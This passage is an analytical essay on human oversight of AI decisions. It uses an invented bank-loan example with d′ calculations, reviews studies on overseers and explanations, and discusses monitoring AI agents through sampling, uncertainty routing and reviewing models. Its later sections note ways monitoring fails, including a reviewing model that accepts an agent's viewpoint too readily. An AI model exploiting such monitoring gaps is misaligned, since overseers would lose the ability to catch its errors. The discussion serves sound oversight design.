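The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If a reviewer flags half the wrong decisions and a tenth of the correct ones, her d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28. If she flagged wrong and correct decisions equally often, her d′ would be 0.

The bank now tries two explanations, one soothing and one checkable. The soothing one is a statement to her that the software has considered the applicant's full record and reached a typical result. The checkable one shows her the name and date of birth in the credit file next to those on the application form. The results below are invented.

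| | No explanation | Soothing explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Correct decisions flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 2.08 |
| Correct judgements | 880 of 1,000 | 927 of 1,000 | 928 of 1,000 |

The soothing explanation makes the officer less willing to object but hardly changes her ability to detect errors. Without any explanation, she could have cut her false alarms to 4% by raising her threshold for objecting, and the model predicts she would then have caught about 16 errors. The checkable explanation improves detection. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, she catches 35 errors with it, compared with the roughly 20 she would have caught without it.

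The last row shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. The two explanations score equally well on it, although 35 errors get through with one and 15 with the other. An officer who approved everything without reading it would score higher than both, with 950 correct judgements.

Whether the soothing explanation does harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If every flagged case gets a second look that settles it correctly, the soothing explanation saves 67 second looks compared with no explanation, but lets ten more errors through. It is worth using only if a missed error is less bad than 6.7 second looks. A bank that counted only its own staff time might accept that trade, even if refused customers objected.

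A bank can calculate these rates only if it knows which decisions were wrong, so it would have to plant errors or have experts re-examine a sample of decisions. It should also report both rates alongside d′, because an officer who almost never objects can have a reasonably high d′ and still catch very few errors.

### Evidence on human overseers

Sterz and colleagues draw on a 2022 review in which Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. The documents called for limits on fully automated decisions and for human discretion, but Green found that people may be ineffective at supervising AI. He wanted institutions to show that people could oversee a system before relying on that oversight. Critics also worry that a human reviewer can serve mainly to make a flawed system look legitimate.

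Later experiments give some support to this concern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted most of the wrong advice whether or not they saw explanations. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, if each kept answer is treated as an objection, people who at first disagreed with the AI had a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.04 without highlighted words and 0.23 with them. The lower figure means they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Both figures are averages across people, and the improvement could be due to chance.

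People can become worse at overseeing an AI system when it is more accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less. More experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one, so experience alone may not keep overseers attentive.

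Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem either. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time after hearing that it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time after hearing that it was 60% accurate.

The evidence on training is mixed. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem for which it lacked context gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants without AI. Brief training on using GPT-4 seemed to increase the drop, which was 29% for users with the training and 16% for users without it. These consultants were using the system to do their own work, and GPT-4 is now old, but the result is a reason for caution if a bank plans to meet its legal duties with a short course. Sterz and colleagues recommend a different kind of training, in which people encounter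 the system's errors before they oversee it.

Other results are more encouraging. The National Academies describe a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues that gave people increasing amounts of information about an AI agent. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by 14%. People must have become better at telling good advice from bad, because a change only in their willingness to object would have improved one measure and worsened the other.

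Buijsman also cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made the AI's answer easier to check. People relied less on wrong advice and performed better overall. Such explanations therefore have some experimental support, but few studies have tested them, and no one should expect an advantage as large as the one in the loan example without a test.

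### Does accuracy make explanation unnecessary?

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently accurate system doesn't need to explain itself. In 2019 Alex London pointed out that doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. A program built to detect criminals from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it performed well on test data, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

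Krishnan adds that developers can look for discrimination in a model without examining its inner workings. For example, the bank could compare refusal rates across groups and correct an unfair pattern using methods that don't require an explanation.

The loan example gives this side some support. The software alone makes 950 correct decisions out of 1,000. If the officer's objections reversed decisions without a second look, the bank would make 880 correct decisions when she had no explanation and 928 when she had the checkable one, both fewer than without her.

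Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Opaque systems also make it harder for institutions to improve by correcting mistakes. An applicant can't challenge a bank's reasoning if she hasn't seen it, and developers who don't know why a model failed will find it harder to prevent the same failure.

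The first part of this reply shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations provide what is missing. Buijsman concedes that the most common kinds of explanation have produced little or no improvement in experiments. He argues that these explanations are a poor test of his view because they didn't help people understand the systems any better. That is a fair point about those methods, but it means his claim rests on a few studies of better explanations.

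He also treats the hotel-review experiment as evidence that people gain nothing from a system with 86% accuracy if they don't follow it. But the system was right on only half of the reviews selected for that experiment, so participants did not lose the benefit of an accurate system by being reluctant to follow it.

The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger, though some mistakes, such as the mixed-up credit file, call for a record more than an explanation of the model. An applicant needs an explanation of the reasoning if the data are right but she thinks one missed payment shouldn't outweigh everything else. Even then, an account of the software may not be enough. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that a black-box model has no recognizable concerns or beliefs, so explanations of it can give causes but not the reasons a person would give. It warns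 that treating these causes as reasons could make people rely too much on the system. Someone at the bank therefore has to explain why a missed payment should count so heavily.

Others defend explanation for reasons that don't depend on outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to the information they need to pursue their interests and challenge mistakes. Bram Vaassen appeals to people's ability to shape their own lives, and Seth Lazar appeals to the legitimacy of power over them. An applicant could have such a claim against a bank even if its decisions were nearly always right, because the claim concerns how the bank treats her.

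Buijsman advises changing the role of opaque systems in hospitals and banks so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to them. He doesn't conclude that these institutions must stop using such systems, and he accepts that the argument from outcomes doesn't count against a system that leads to better results despite these difficulties. In one project, AI suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about sepsis, and the doctor diagnoses the patient from the tests. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a concern from either led to further checks. This method found more cancers than the usual screening by two radiologists, with less work.

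The closest model for the bank is a health insurer whose AI system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who decide without AI help. A bank could likewise let the software approve high-scoring applicants and have officers assess everyone else from scratch. Every refusal would then come from a person who could explain it. The arrangement would take more staff time, and officers would still know that the software hadn't approved the applicant. It also works less well for loans than for insurance claims. Buijsman reasons that nobody needs to contest an approved claim, but a wrongly approved loan can leave a borrower with a debt she can't repay.

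### When there are too many steps to read

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to prepare one decision. If the bank's loan agents take 25 steps for each application, 1,000 applications produce 25,000 steps. At 30 seconds per step, reading them all would take about 208 hours, or a full working day for 26 officers.

The bank could read a random sample of the 1,000 applications. A sample of 50 would contain, on average, 2.5 of the 50 wrong decisions. This would help the bank estimate how often its agents go wrong, but it would leave more than 47 wrong decisions unread. Rare failures are even harder to find this way. If the agents make a disastrous mistake in one application out of 1,000, the bank would have to read about 3,000 applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

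It could instead send people the cases the system is uncertain about. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people working with the system made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from that set. But uncertainty doesn't reveal every error, since an agent that has opened the wrong woman's credit file may be entirely confident in the score it calculates.

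Another AI model could read all the applications and pass the suspicious ones to the officer. Suppose it flags 40 of the 50 wrong decisions and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The officer then reads 135 applications instead of 1,000, and nobody sees the ten errors the model missed. If she still catches 70% of the errors she sees, she will catch 28, compared with the 35 she caught by reading all 1,000 with a checkable explanation.

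The officer now has to oversee the reviewing model as well as the loan agents. When the model flags a case, it can show her the step and the record that caused the concern, such as two dates of birth that don't match, and she can check them. It gives her nothing to check when it passes a case, so the bank needs to sample the 865 applications that the model passed. They contain ten errors, so a random 100 would include only about one, and the bank would have to combine samples over many weeks to learn how many errors the model misses.

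A second reviewing model would help only if it failed on different cases from the first. A reviewing model may also accept the agents' viewpoint too readily, as METR's investigators found after the Hugging Face attack. Reading an agent's chain of thought can help a reviewer, but how much it helps depends on the model and the behaviour. At some point a person has to compare the result with something that no model wrote, such as the original credit file.

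Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that overseers need to be able to establish what an agent did, on whose authority and for what purpose, but don't need to understand its internal workings. Oversight stops being intelligible when the chain of delegated tasks is too complex for people to follow or revise. One response is to limit what the agent may do without further approval, such as by capping its spending or restricting it to certain tasks. A bank might let its agents collect documents and draft letters but require an officer's approval before they send a refusal. The officer would then review one decision instead of 25 steps, but would still need the records behind it.

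Mateescu also worries that people who delegate a task for long enough will lose the ability to judge whether it was done well. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but a bank could guard against the risk cheaply by having each officer decide a few applications a week from the original documents before seeing the agents' recommendations. This would keep officers in practice and provide independent decisions to compare with the agents' work.
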